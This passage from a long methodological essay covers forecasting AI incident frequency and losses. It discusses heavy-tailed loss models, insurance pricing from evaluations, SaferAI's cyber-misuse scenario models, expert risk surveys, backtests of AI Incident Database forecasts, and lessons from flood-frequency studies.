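If the shape ξ is 0.8, halving the number of failures lowers the rate of very large losses only if the loss per failure grows by a factor of less than 1.74. In a model conditioned on the score, the score would have a negative coefficient *c* in the incident rate and a positive coefficient *g* in the scale of losses. Each additional point would then multiply the rate of very large losses by e^(c + g/ξ), which can be above 1 even when the total number of incidents is falling.

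In cases of misuse, a more capable model may help more attackers succeed, so *c* could be positive for cyberattacks and negative for accidents. If the analyst pools the two types of incident, the effects may cancel out and the score may seem irrelevant. Fitting each type separately avoids this but leaves even fewer incidents for each estimate.

Safety tests provide little direct information about the largest losses. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity, so the worst type counts only four times as much as the mildest, whereas a $100 million incident costs 100 times as much as a $1 million one. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters. They ran 26 customer service tasks five times each, and a disaster that happens once in 1,000 attempts would have only a 12 percent chance of appearing in those 130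 attempts.

### Pricing insurance from test results

Trout and colleagues nevertheless want insurers to price policies from test results, because loss records are scarce and quickly become outdated. Their outline of a premium is

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The last three factors in the numerator adjust for the AI system's design and safeguards, the customer's industry, and the possibility that one fault causes losses for many customers at once. Severity is estimated from past incidents and from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail badly, while probability is estimated from performance evaluations, which simulate the work the system will do.

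Suppose an agent fails in 20 of 10,000 simulated tasks, each failure costs $500 on average, and the customer expects to run a million tasks a year. The expected annual loss is then 0.002 × $500 × 1,000,000, or $1 million. With a 10 percent profit margin and no other adjustments, the premium is about $1.1 million.

The calculation is reasonable for frequent, small failures. If the same 10,000 tests contain no severe failures, the one-sided 95% upper limit on their rate is about 3 in 10,000, which would allow 300 severe failures a year. The insurer needs another reason to believe the number is close to zero. Trout and colleagues suggest that red teaming can establish an upper limit on severity. Red teaming can show that a certain kind of damage is possible, but a red team's failure to cause worse damage doesn't prove that worse damage can't happen. A restriction such as a payment limit that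 the agent cannot change is much better evidence of a limit on losses.

Test results improve on industry averages because they describe the customer's own system, including its safeguards, as it works now. Trout and colleagues distinguish them from general benchmarks, which they call "blunt instruments" that suit initial screening better than pricing. They also note that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers by up to 25 percent based on security measures. Adjustments of that size seem a sensible use of AI test results, which can help insurers rank customers even if they cannot determine how much to charge overall.

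Lower premiums for better scores would give customers a reason to tune their systems to the test. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimizing for reliability scores could create false confidence if the underlying failures remain. Trout and colleagues recommend frequent testing, for example every quarter, with the latest methods. This makes tuning harder, but a change in score may come from the new test instead of the system. Repeating some private questions each quarter would keep some of the results comparable over time. Kelly and colleagues have published only about a fifth of their exam, so most of it could be used this way.

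### Separating indicators that rise together

AI use and test scores have risen together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. If two covariates have a correlation of *r*, the standard error of each coefficient is larger than it would be for uncorrelated covariates by a factor of

1 / √(1 − r²)

| Correlation | Standard errors multiplied by | Data needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|
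| 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.8 times as much |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 5.3 times |
| 0.98 | 5.0 | 25 times |
| 0.995 | 10 | 100 times |

Correlations this high arise easily between indicators that both rise steadily over time. If two indicators each rise in a straight line for five years, with independent fluctuations that typically equal about ten weeks of growth, their correlation is about 0.98. Task length is especially prone to this problem. AISI fits an exponential curve to its results, so the logarithm of task length rises in a nearly straight line and contains almost the same information as the date.

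The combined effect of two such indicators is much easier to estimate than their separate effects. At a correlation of 0.98, with both on the same scale, the standard error for the sum of the coefficients is a tenth of the standard error for their difference. Suppose the record shows that incidents double when use and scores each rise by one unit. If both rise by another unit, the analyst can forecast another doubling without knowing which is responsible. If only use rises, the forecast could be anything from no change to a doubling, or more if higher scores reduce failures.

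Comparing developers in the same month avoids part of the problem. For developer *i* in month *t*, the model becomes

log λᵢₜ = aₜ + b log Eᵢₜ + c zᵢₜ

The term *a*ₜ takes a separate value each month and absorbs anything that affects all developers equally, such as general press interest in AI. The estimates of *b* and *c* then depend only on differences between developers. Comparing sectors can help estimate *b*, because banks and hospitals may adopt the same model at different speeds. A new version can help estimate *c* if a developer replaces the old one overnight, because the score jumps while use hardly changes.

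Such comparisons still require many incidents. If two developers' systems are used equally and one has a 25 percent lower incident rate, an analyst needs nearly 400 incidents in total for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than that for all developers in 2025. Insurance claims for small losses could eventually provide enough data, but severe incidents could not.

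Some biases would remain even with more data. Customers may choose the most reliable model for their riskiest work, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. A new version may also come with new safeguards, so the estimated effect of its benchmark score would also include the effect of those safeguards.

### Scenario models fed by benchmarks

These comparisons can't help with a severe event that has never occurred, but an analyst can describe how it might happen and estimate each step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines a risk scenario as a sequence of causal steps from a source of danger to a harm. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used a benchmark to estimate the chance of success at one step of a cyberattack.

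Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended this to nine complete scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. The project came from SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management. Each model calculates

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

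An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The researchers first estimated every factor for attackers without AI, using historical data and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.

The researchers considered 24 benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither benchmark measures skill at deceiving people, which phishing depends on, so the researchers assumed that progress on technical tasks gave some indication of progress in deception.

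Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. They answered individually, discussed their reasons and then answered again. For the full set of scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert reviewed the results.

The AI systems available in October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to get in the attackers' way. These simulated experts also often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original ones. A range skewed toward high values has a mean above its best guess, so making it more symmetrical lowered the mean even where the best guess had barely changed.

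In the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in damage were sometimes more than ten times as high as those of the simulated experts. Small disagreements compound when the four factors are multiplied. Someone who overestimates each factor by 50 percent gets a result about five times too high. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

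Scenario models are also limited by the benchmarks they use. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the tasks in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half in 2025. The highest level in the scenario models is an AI system that solves every task on both benchmarks, so any improvement in AI beyond that level would not change the estimated risk.

In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which presents the same project, one critic argued that experts should estimate total damage directly. Attacks might soar if they became very profitable, or heavy losses might lead defenders to improve their security. An expert can consider both possibilities, while the scenario models treat their factors as independent. The researchers agreed that this was a serious limitation, but replied that narrow questions were easier to answer and cited older studies in which breaking a problem into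 parts had improved estimates. They also noted that experts who estimate a total may each have a different scenario in mind.

The critic's objection seems strongest for forecasts several years ahead, when attackers and defenders have had time to respond. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that models based on past data soon become obsolete because attackers constantly adapt. The step-by-step approach is more useful for deciding which defense to improve, because it shows which assumption contributes most to the total. The researchers hope to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to check the models.

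### Expert forecasts conditional on AI progress

Forecasters can also estimate a risk separately for different levels of AI progress, as in a May and June 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's forecasts.

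| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

With these forecasts, we can use AI progress as an indicator without any record of catastrophes. Someone who considers the two scenarios equally likely, and ignores anything between them, would put the risk by 2050 at 3 percent. If AI passes milestones that make rapid progress more likely, the estimate moves toward 5 percent. But the difference between the scenarios may not be due to AI progress alone, because a world with rapid progress may also differ in its politics and regulation.

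The survey also asked about an AI-caused event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, which is closer to the legal definitions of a severe incident. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of this by the end of 2050, and the median member of the public gave 35 percent. Assuming it happens, experts gave a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2031 and 50 percent by 2035. Multiplying the expert medians gives a rough estimate of about 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035.

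A constant rate of 0.04 events a year would give 20, 32 and 62 percent for the three dates, almost the same as the experts' forecasts. The experts could still expect the rate to grow. If they are unsure whether the true rate is high or low, many years without an event would suggest that it is low, which can offset the growth they expect.

Cybercrime forecasts are easier to test than forecasts of global catastrophe, which can't be checked against a track record. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27 percent a year. The forecasts imply growth of about 14 percent a year if AI progress is slow and 22 percent if it is rapid. If the recent trend continued, losses would reach $87 billion in 2031, more than the median forecast in either scenario. The experts may have good reasons to expect slower growth, but a forecaster who used AI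 progress as an indicator would have to beat this extrapolation to show that the indicator helped. The first evidence will come from the 2026 losses, which have a median forecast of $25 billion with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress.

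## How to test a conditioned model, and the backtests on AI incidents

Suppose a database records 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 severe incidents in five successive years, while an indicator such as the logarithm of AI use rises by one point a year. A constant model estimates 12 / 5 = 2.4 incidents a year. A conditioned model estimates that each point multiplies the rate by 1.57, so its fitted rate rises from 0.8 in the first year to 4.9 in the fifth. The conditioned model fits the record much more closely, but a close fit alone is no reason to trust its forecast for the sixth year.

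### Fit and prediction

Adding an indicator can never worsen the best fit, because setting its coefficient *b* to zero gives back the constant model. Analysts use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. The test statistic is

D = 2(log L₁ − log L₀)

where *L*₁ is the highest likelihood that the conditioned model can reach and *L*₀ is the highest for the constant model. If the indicator has no effect, *D* exceeds 3.84 about 5 percent of the time. In the example *D* is 4.3, so the indicator passes, with a *p*-value of about 0.04.

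Information criteria instead charge a model for each parameter it estimates. The best known is Akaike's:

AIC = 2k − 2 log L

Here *k* is the number of parameters, and a lower value is better. Adding one parameter lowers the value if *D* is above 2, which happens 16 percent of the time with a useless indicator. The Bayesian information criterion replaces 2*k* with *k* log *n*. If *n* is the number of incidents, 12, then *D* must exceed 2.5. The indicator in the example meets both thresholds.

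Passing means much less if the analyst has tried many indicators. With ten useless indicators that are unrelated to each other, the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent for the likelihood-ratio test and 82 percent for Akaike's criterion. Anything else that rose in a straight line over the same five years, such as the calendar year, would get the same *D* of 4.3.

Neither method tests the forecast. Akaike's criterion estimates how well a model would predict new data collected under the same conditions, which here means indicator values from 1 to 5. The forecast for the sixth year depends on the same relationship holding at an indicator value of 6.

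A more specialized test concerns only the largest losses. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) describes a model in which covariates change how often extremes occur but not how heavy the tail is. For very large *y*,

P(loss > y | x) ≈ c(x) × P(loss > y)

If *c*(*x*) is 2 when AI use is high, extreme losses are twice as likely then as on average. The test checks whether *c*(*x*) equals 1 everywhere, which would mean the covariates have no effect on extremes. The model suits AI losses in one respect, since it does not require estimating how the shape changes. But the test relies on the few largest losses, so it would probably miss most real effects in a short record.

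### Three rival forecasts

The example gives three different forecasts for the sixth year:

| Model | Assumption about the sixth year | Forecast | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant model | The five-year average continues | 2.4 | 1.4 to 4.2 |
| Updated constant model | The rate stays at its fitted value for the fifth year | 4.9 | 2.2 to 11 |
| Conditioned model, trend extrapolated | The indicator rises another point and has the same effect as before | 7.7 | 2.5 to 24 |

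A backtest should include all three. If it compares only the first and the last, the conditioned model may do better simply because it gives more weight to recent years. The updated constant model also has that advantage, without assuming further growth. If the updated model does as well as the extrapolated trend, the indicator has helped to estimate the current rate but not to predict how the rate will change. Last year's count is also worth including, because it reflects recent conditions without using an indicator.

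Extrapolating a trend is most dangerous when somebody acts to stop it. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) examines more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts, which are instructions written to get around a model's safeguards, from December 2022 to December 2023. The number of prompts trended upward until June 2023, when OpenAI made ChatGPT harder to jailbreak, and then trended downward. A forecast that extrapolated the trend in May would have been too high, and the updated constant model would have come closer. Cebrian and colleagues also project what would have happened without the change, but nobody can check that projection.

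### Backtests with a moving cut-off

In a backtest, the analyst picks a cut-off date, fits each model to the earlier data, forecasts the next period and scores the forecasts. The analyst then moves the cut-off forward by one period and repeats the process. If the models need at least three years of data to fit, a five-year record allows only two such tests.

The result is valid only if the analyst uses nothing that became known after the cut-off. This restriction covers the indicator data too, since companies and survey organizations often publish figures on AI use months late and revise them afterward.

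Incident counts can also change after a backtest's cut-off date. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* gives 346 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, while Stanford HAI later gave 362. A forecaster working in January 2026 had only the lower figure. The difference is small, but it would be larger for a cut-off in the middle of a year.

In a backtest, the hardest leak of later information to prevent is through the model's design. An analyst who has seen the whole record knows which indicator rose at the right time, which threshold gave sensible results and when the trend changed. Refitting the coefficients at each cut-off does not undo design choices based on that knowledge. The only complete protection is to test the model on forecasts published before the outcomes are known.

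### Scores for rare events

A forecast of 2.4 incidents can't simply be marked right or wrong, so the analyst needs a rule that scores the whole set of probabilities. The rule should be proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, and lower is better. Treating each rate in the example as certain, the Poisson formula gives these scores for three possible outcomes:

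| Model | 2 incidents happen | 4 happen | 8 happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant model (2.4) | 1.3 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Updated constant model (4.9) | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Extrapolated trend (7.7) | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Each model scores best in one column, so a single year is weak evidence of which is best. The updated constant model never scores very badly. Forecasters should average over their uncertainty about the rate, which would make the worst scores in the table less extreme.

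For a yes-or-no event, such as at least one incident above $100 million, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). It barely changes between small probabilities. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1 percent scores 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1 percent scores 0.998. Their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. For an insurer, the expected cost of claims differs tenfold between those two forecasts, so the log score seems the better choice.

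Forecasts of dollar losses need a score for continuous quantities. The log score works if the probability density replaces the probability. The analyst can also use the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. But if the mean AI loss is infinite, the average of this score won't converge, however many losses the analyst collects. Scoring the logarithm of the loss solves that problem.

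### Why disasters alone are a bad test

After a disaster, people look for whoever predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why this rewards the wrong forecasters. The paper simulates an outcome whose unpredictable part has twice the variance of its predictable part. One forecaster knows the predictable part and reports the correct distribution. A second knows only the long-run distribution, much like someone using a constant model. The third, the "extremist", knows as much as the first but always shifts the forecast up by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome.

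The table gives their average scores, first for all outcomes and then for only the highest 5 percent. Lower is better throughout.

| Forecaster | Absolute error, all | Absolute error, highest 5% | Log score, all | Log score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct distribution | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

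The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. Using a proper score does not prevent this, because dropping the ordinary outcomes makes the score improper. If only outcomes above some level count, a forecaster does best by giving no probability to anything below that level. In AI, this would mean forecasting a catastrophe every year, since the years without one would not count.

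The problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. In the simulation, when the predictable part of the outcome dominates, the correct forecaster also scores best on the extreme outcomes. Severe AI incidents are surely closer to the hard-to-predict case.

Lerch and colleagues review scores that emphasize extremes while staying proper. The simplest to explain is the censored likelihood score. With a threshold *r*,

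score = −log f(y) if y ≥ r
score = −log F(r) if y < r

where *f* is the forecast density and *F*(*r*) is the forecast probability of staying below the threshold. An outcome below *r* still counts, but only as a non-event, so crying wolf has a cost. With the threshold at the same 5 percent level, the correct forecaster scores 0.164, the long-run forecaster 0.204 and the extremist 2.205. A threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up only the Brier scores above *r*, also puts the extremist last.

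Weighted scores are not automatically better for comparing models, though. To decide whether a difference in scores could be chance, forecasters often use the Diebold-Mariano test, which divides the average difference by its standard error:

t = √n × (average score of model 1 − average score of model 2) / σ̂

Here *n* is the number of forecasts and σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the differences. Values beyond about ±1.96 are significant at the 5 percent level when *n* is large. Lerch and colleagues compared a correct normal distribution with a heavier-tailed alternative, in samples large enough to contain about five tail observations. At extreme thresholds, the test had much more power with the plain log score than with any weighted score.

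When one of two forecasts is exactly right, no test is more powerful than one based on the ratio of their likelihoods, and the difference between their total plain log scores is the logarithm of that ratio. A weighted score discards evidence from ordinary outcomes. But no AI incident model will be exactly right, and a model can score better on the plain log score by describing small losses well even if it describes large ones badly. I would therefore apply the plain log score only to losses above the threshold used for fitting, and report a weighted score beside it.

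To focus on dangerous periods, analysts can select them by forecast instead of by outcome. If a model gave each of 20 months a 30 percent chance of a severe incident, about six of those months should have had one. This check is fair because the forecasts were made before anyone knew the outcomes.

### How many incidents a test needs

A good score can't make up for a lack of incidents. Suppose an analyst compares two periods of equal length. If the rate has not changed, each incident has a probability of 1/2 of falling in the second period. If the rate has doubled, the probability is 2/3. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the total number of incidents must be about

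n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(2/9)) / (2/3 − 1/2)]² ≈ 68

or roughly 70 in round numbers. Smaller changes take many more incidents:

| Change in the rate | Incidents needed in both periods together |
|---|---|
| Rises by half | 194 |
| Doubles | 68 |
| Triples | 29 |
| Rises fivefold | 15 |
| Rises tenfold | 9 |

If the rate of severe incidents doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 a year, collecting 70 of them would take 116 years, with 58 years at each rate. The existing record is far too small to test a model on the rarer kinds of harm. In an earlier version of its incident tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative graded only one incident above "negligible" for direct environmental damage.

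Fixing the forecasts in advance considerably reduces the number of incidents needed for the test, because the analyst no longer has to estimate the first period's rate from the same small record. Suppose the constant model forecasts 9 incidents over some period and the conditioned model forecasts 18. The analyst decides beforehand to prefer the conditioned model if at least 15 happen. The chance of at least 15 is 4 percent if the constant model is right and 79 percent if the conditioned model is right.

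How long this takes depends on the severity threshold. In the invented example with six incidents a year above $1 million, the constant model's 9 incidents would take 18 months to accumulate. At $100 million, where the rate is 0.06 a year, they would take 150 years. So a conditioned model for very large AI losses can be tested directly only at much lower thresholds, and its forecasts for $100 million incidents would still depend on the fitted tail.

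### A trend fitted to the AI Incident Database

Total counts of incidents of all sizes are large enough to test. At an AI forecasting hackathon in November 2025, a team fitted a Poisson regression to the AI Incident Database's annual counts. The covariate was time, with a break in the trend around 2021 and extra weight on recent years. A separate model divided each total among seven risk domains, such as misinformation and malicious use. The team published a longer account in January 2026.

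The median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, with a 90 percent interval for 2030 of roughly 1,250 to 2,500. The team describes this as a 6- to 11-fold increase, measured from a base of 215 incidents. The paper at one point attributes that base to 2025, but its table gives 215 as the count for 2024. Measured from the 2025 forecast, the interval represents a 4- to 8-fold increase.

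The team backtested the model one year ahead for 2022, 2023 and 2024. The naive baseline was the average of the three previous years, scaled up by the recent growth rate. The last column shows the previous year's count, which was not part of the team's test.

| Year | Recorded | Trend model | Naive baseline | Previous year's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | Wrong by about 3 | |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 128 | 98 |
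| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 160 | 149 |

The trend model's forecasts for 2022, 2023 and 2024 were too low by 7, 19 and 5 percent. Its average error was 15.7 incidents, against 26.4 for the baseline. But the baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, so the trend model's advantage comes entirely from 2024, when the baseline missed by 55 incidents. The Diebold-Mariano statistic for the absolute errors is about −0.8, and with only three forecasts, even a value much further from zero would be weak evidence of a real difference.

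The team argues that doing well in 2024 matters most, because a forecast of acceleration is most useful when growth is fast. That reasonably describes what regulators need, but judging models this way comes close to the forecaster's dilemma, since a model that always predicts rapid growth will look best in the years when growth is rapid.

The comparison with the previous year's count is more informative. That forecast assumes no growth and missed by 51 incidents in 2023 and 66 in 2024, much more than either model with growth. The naive baseline also assumes growth, and the team did not include a constant model. The backtest therefore gives some evidence that extrapolating growth predicts the number of database entries, but hardly any about which way of extrapolating is best.

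Two features made the test easier than real forecasting. The team placed the break at 2021 after seeing that counts had risen from about then, but a forecaster at the end of 2021 could not have known that the trend had changed. The counts for earlier years also came from a recent copy of the database, which included incidents that editors had added later. A stricter test is possible because the database has weekly snapshots going back to March 2021.

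The intervals have a similar problem. All three recorded totals fell inside the 90 percent intervals, but the team had tuned the width on those same three years. With a slightly lower setting, the 2023 interval missed the recorded total. Even without tuning, intervals that each had only a 70 percent chance of containing the recorded total would contain all three 34 percent of the time.

A plain Poisson forecast of 120 would have given less than a 1 percent chance of the 149 incidents recorded in 2023, so the model had to allow for more variation. The team used a negative binomial process, and its intervals in the one-year-ahead backtest had an average relative width of 1.68. The interval for 2030 is too narrow. Its width is only about 0.66 times its median, which would make the forecast more precise in relative terms five years ahead than the backtest was one year ahead. Starting from 302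 incidents, growth of 30 percent a year would give about 1,120 in 2030, and growth of 55 percent, the database's rate in 2025, would give about 2,700. Both are outside the interval.

### How the forecast has done since

The forecast of 302 incidents for 2025 was 17 percent below Stanford HAI's count of 362. Part of the gap comes from different copies of the data, because Stanford HAI has 233 incidents for 2024 and the team has 215. Scaling the forecast to Stanford HAI's 2024 count gives 327, which is 10 percent too low. The team also made the forecast by scaling up most of the year's incidents, so it was not a full year-ahead forecast.

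The median forecast for 2026 is 438, which can be roughly checked against new entries in the AI Incident Database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 108 new entries from November 2025 through January 2026, 109 from February through April, and 148 from May through July. In mid-November 2026, the newest entry on the database's front page was number 1828, which implies another 210 since the end of July.

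These dates show when incidents were entered, rather than when the harm occurred. Of the first 122 entries in the May to July batch, 72 concern events in 2026, 47 concern earlier years and three have no date. If about 60 percent of all the entries since February concern 2026, roughly 280 incidents from that year had been entered by mid-November. Reaching the forecast of 438 would take almost 160 more, from the last weeks of the year and from later additions. The forecast looks a little high at the moment, but nobody can score it properly before 2027.

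The number of entries also depends on where the editors look. Reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search local coverage and then work backward through earlier incidents there. This search produced a cluster of entries, which Atherton warns against reading as a measure of how often harm occurred. No indicator of AI use or capability could have predicted that cluster, so a backtest would unfairly penalize a model for missing it.

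### Scenarios from the OECD's monitor

In January 2025, Cebrian and colleagues published projections of AI incidents and hazards worldwide, based on data from the OECD's monitor for January 2018 to October 2024. The monthly count had risen from about 20 in 2018 to more than 500 in late 2023, and it peaked at 844 in early 2024. The projections used exponential smoothing, which forecasts from an average of past values, weighted toward recent ones, and can also extend a trend estimated the same way.

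In the worst of their three scenarios, incidents and hazards exceed 2,500 a month by 2030. In the average case they reach about 1,000 a month, and in the best case they decline after 2025. From late 2023, the worst case implies growth of very roughly 28 percent a year and the average case 11 percent. The hackathon team's median implies 44 percent a year from 2024 to 2030, but for a different database.

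Cebrian and colleagues associate the worst case with unchecked adoption of AI and the best with strong regulation. But exponential smoothing uses only past values of the series, not data on adoption or regulation, so if incidents do decline, the forecast will provide no evidence that regulation was the reason. The scenarios also range from a fall to a fivefold rise with no probabilities attached, so no proper score can be computed for the forecast.

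Later data do not show which scenario is closest, because the OECD has since changed its method and begun to reprocess old entries. In the series that Stanford HAI shows, which leaves out hazards, the highest monthly count up to January 2026 was 435 incidents, in that month, and the six-month average was 326. The peak of 844 no longer appears. The new high is some evidence against an early decline, but the levels in the old and new series are not comparable. Forecasts are easier to test if forecasters save a copy of the data and specify exactly which count they are predicting.

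### The test that is still missing

Both forecasts use time as their only covariate, so they test no leading indicator, and both predict the number of incidents regardless of severity. No published study appears to fit an extreme value model with leading indicators to the severity of real AI incidents and test it against one with constant parameters.

A first version of that test would need dated losses above a fairly low threshold, so it would not require a catastrophe. The losses should be measured in dollars rather than severity grades. The test would also need records of each indicator's value when forecasters could first see it, and forecasts from all three rival models published in advance.

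Testing the severity forecasts would take longer than testing the rate. If one model forecasts a scale of $2 million and another $4 million, both with a shape of 0.8, telling them apart with 80 percent power takes roughly 35 losses above $1 million. At six such losses a year, the test would take about six years. By then, the AI systems behind the first losses would be long out of use. An insurer or group of insurers with 60 such losses a year could finish the test in about seven months.

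## What tests in banking, flood and road-safety records found

Some river gauges have more than a century of flood measurements, so hydrologists can fit constant and conditioned models to the early years of a record and see which better predicts the later years. AI incident records are still too short for this test. Banking and road safety also have far more recorded events than AI does, but researchers in those fields have more often compared how well their models fit the data used to build them.

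### Predicting the second half of a river's record

In 2017, *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies* reported such a test of the three rival forecasts on 1,250 American records of the highest flow in each year. There is no separate rate to estimate with one value a year, so the paper uses a single distribution for the annual maximum, the log-Pearson type III, which is a skewed bell curve for the logarithm of the flow. The researchers estimated its parameters from the first half of each record and evaluated the forecasts on the second half.

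The constant model did best overall, and extrapolating the trend was rarely the best choice. However, the updated constant model, which assumes no further change, was strongly preferable to the other two models on rivers where physical changes in the watershed, such as those caused by human activity, had already affected flows in the first half of the record. The paper recommends it for estimating current flood risk in such watersheds.

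An earlier version of the test gave somewhat more support for using trends. *Flood Risk Analysis Using Non-Stationary Models* (Luke, Sanders and colleagues, 2015) compared a constant and a conditioned model on 1,548 records. Among records with a trend, the constant model predicted better about 70 percent of the time, but the conditioned model always predicted better when the record was longer than 55 years. The conditioned model also did markedly better when the researchers identified changing watersheds by their runoff coefficient, the share of rainfall that reaches the river, instead of by a trend in the floods themselves. The 2017 paper found extrapolation rarely worthwhile, so the 55-year figure is better read as a sign that record length matters than as a dependable cut-off.

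The Rabbit River in Michigan illustrates how a real trend can make forecasts worse. USGS's *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* (2025), from the US Geological Survey, puts its typical annual peak at 540 cubic feet per second in 1966 and 900 in 2020. That is growth of about 1 percent a year, but a single year's peak can easily be 40 percent below the trend line or 67 percent above it. Suppose an analyst had only the first 27 years and wanted to forecast the typical peak over the next 27:

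| Forecast | Bias if growth continues at 1 percent | 95% margin from chance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant model | 23% too low | Factor of 1.2 |
| Updated constant model | 12% too low | Factor of 1.5 |
| Extrapolated trend | None | Factor of 2.0 |

When bias and chance are combined, the updated constant model has the smallest typical error here and the extrapolated trend has the largest. On a river with no trend, the constant model would be much more accurate. The uncertainty in an estimated trend falls by a factor of about 2.8 each time the record doubles in length, which is probably why conditioned models did better on long records.

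Testing a trend for significance before extrapolating it can make the extrapolation worse. With 27 years of data from the Rabbit River, an upward trend would be significant at the 5 percent level only if it were estimated at about 2.5 percent a year or more. An analyst who extrapolated only significant trends would therefore use a figure at least two and a half times the true one.

### Conditioning floods on a cause

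Using time as a covariate does not explain why a change in floods would continue, so USGS also tried annual precipitation, temperature and snowfall at 153 gauges in nine states, all with a significant trend or an abrupt shift in their floods. It accepted a climate variable only if that variable had changed in a direction that could explain the change in floods. At 55 of the gauges, none of the three variables met this condition.

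Where one did, the climate variable explained more of the variation in floods, an average of 34 percent compared with 13 percent for models based on time. But the 34 percent comes from matching each year's flood with precipitation, temperature or snowfall in the same year, which nobody knows in advance, so it doesn't show that the climate variable would forecast better. To estimate the flood risk for 2020, USGS needed a probability distribution for the climate variable in that year, which it got from a regression on time. The method therefore still extrapolated over time, using climate instead of floods, which may be why the two methods gave estimates within 25 percent of each other about three-quarters of the time.

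Conditioning AI incidents on use likewise helps only if use is easier to forecast than the incidents themselves.

The covariates made the typical estimate slightly less certain. For the 100-year flood, which has a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any year, the median 95% interval ran from 28 percent below the estimate to 38 percent above it with constant parameters. It ran from 32 percent below to 43 percent above with time as the covariate, and from 26 percent below to 55 percent above with a climate variable. At some gauges, the upper limit was more than 400 percent above the estimate. Such wide intervals occurred where records were shorter than 70 years, floods varied widely around the fitted line, or there were several large outliers.

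These intervals leave out uncertainty about the form of the change. At the South Branch Two Rivers in Minnesota, tests find evidence of both a gradual trend and a sudden shift in 1961. A trend model estimates the 100-year flood for 2020 at 9,462 cubic feet per second, while a single-step model estimates it at 5,287. The same ambiguity arose at 107 of the 153 gauges.

Evidence from outside the flood record can sometimes settle what kind of change occurred. On the Wild Rice River in North Dakota, precipitation and soil moisture rose abruptly in the early 1990s, and floods began occurring in summer as well as spring. This supports modeling the change as a step, which raises the estimated 100-year flood from 2,586 to 5,321 cubic feet per second. USGS compared its estimates with one another, not with later floods, so its report shows how much conditioning can change an estimate but not how often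 it improves a prediction.

*Comparing Flood Projection Approaches Across Hydro‐Climatologically Diverse United States River Basins* (2021) tests flood models on later data from 233 basins. It compares models that assume no change over time, models based on a trend, models based on precipitation, and detailed simulations of how water moves through each basin. The researchers ran the precipitation models and the simulations once with observed weather and once with weather from climate models. This separates errors in the relationship between rain and floods from errors in predicting the rain.

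The precipitation models were useful for projecting changes across a region, and the simulations for projecting the direction of change in a single basin. When the weather inputs came from climate models, the precipitation approach was more accurate and more precise than the simulations, after allowing for model error, so more detail about the mechanism did not guarantee a better forecast. Analysts could likewise run AI backtests twice, first with the actual growth in use and then with the growth that forecasters expected at the time.

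### Simpler ways to allow for change

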